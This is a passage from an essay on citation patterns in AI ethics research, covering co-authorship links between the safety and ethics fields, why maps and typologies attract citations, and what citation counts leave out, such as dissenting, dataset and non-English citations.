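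Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They found that 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most routes in this network go through a few very well-connected authors, whichever groups they join, so there is little support for the claim that contact between these two fields is especially fragile.

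Another of their results is more convincing. Among pairs with one researcher from each field, only 16.9 per cent were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were assigned at random. The fields are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance.

Co-authorship would be a poor guide to the older debates on moral agency. Matthias, Sparrow, Himma and Johnson each wrote their best-known contributions alone, so these papers would create no links in a network of co-authors, although the four were plainly taking part in the same discussion. Roytburg and Miller recognised that their method misses the influence people have through being read.

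### Why maps and typologies attract citations

It is probably no accident that Burrell's paper and the 2016 map both offer a short list that other people can borrow.

A published list of concerns saves researchers from having to invent their own way to organise examples. Barn (2020), in *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns*, used the map's six concerns to sort British media coverage of algorithms, and justified the choice partly by the "dominance of that framework". Each author who adopts a scheme because others use it gives the next author a better reason to do the same. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar advantage for famous scientists. He named it the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

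Borrowing a classification scheme can be useful even when people do it partly for convenience. If ten people sort their cases under the same six headings, a reader can compare the results. But when a scheme is popular, people can more easily overlook a problem that fits none of its headings.

Reviews gain citations because authors cite them in place of the works they summarise. An author who needs support for the claim that algorithms can discriminate may cite only the review by Tsamados and colleagues, and the person who discovered the discrimination gets no citation. This saves space, and journals with strict length limits encourage it. Over the years, though, it shifts credit from original researchers to people who write reviews.

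A neat list or a broad overview does not guarantee many citations. Danaher and colleagues also tried to organise a field, in a 2017 paper in the same journal, but in 2024 it had about a seventh as many citations as "The ethics of algorithms" (2016). Timing may explain part of the difference, since the earlier papers appeared in the year of ProPublica's investigation and the adoption of the GDPR, when many people needed something to cite on algorithms. The titles may also have helped, because "the ethics of algorithms" is what a newcomer would type into a search engine.

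Burrell's distinction between kinds of opacity also earned its citations by being useful in practice, not just convenient, since each kind needs a different remedy.

### What citations leave out

Researchers cite work they disagree with as well as work they accept, so citation counts don't measure agreement. Northpointe's researchers cited ProPublica to reject its conclusion, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf used Floridi and Sanders's method to argue that designers stay responsible for their programs. Citations by opponents may be especially common in machine ethics, because a bold claim like "programs are moral agents" prompts many replies.

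Many citations have nothing to do with a work's argument. Of the 75 FAccT papers that used an existing dataset, 13 used the COMPAS data. These papers had to cite the source of the data even if they weren't about bail in Florida. Other citations are a formality in an opening paragraph, and some are wrong, such as those crediting ProPublica with findings about prison sentences. A citation count gives all of these the same weight as a citation from someone whose thinking the work changed.

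Journal indexes also don't record influence outside universities. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's analysis when it decided Eric Loomis's case and set the warnings that Wisconsin judges receive with a defendant's score. That citation probably mattered more to defendants than several hundred in journals. By contrast, plenty of scholars cite the Andersons' work on medical dilemmas, but as far as anyone knows, no hospital uses the rule.

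Many databases cover books and conference papers less well than journal articles. Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues took their 1,437 papers only from journals. A journal author could still cite Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* or a paper from FAccT, but the study did not count the references inside books and FAccT papers. Philosophers often develop their views in books, and computer scientists publish their most important work at conferences, so the counts under-represent the works that each group considers essential.

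Work in languages other than English is the hardest to see. Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues included only articles in English, and Bakiner searched for English phrases. *Whose fairness?* examines how concentrated research on bias has become, but even its comparison of countries by citations includes only those with at least ten papers, so it leaves out a country where two or three people write about local lending or policing.

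Citation counts can also miss influence across languages. An Ecuadorian university journal published a Spanish translation of Mittelstadt and colleagues' map. Students may learn the six concerns from the translation and cite it, but a database may list it as a separate work or not at all.
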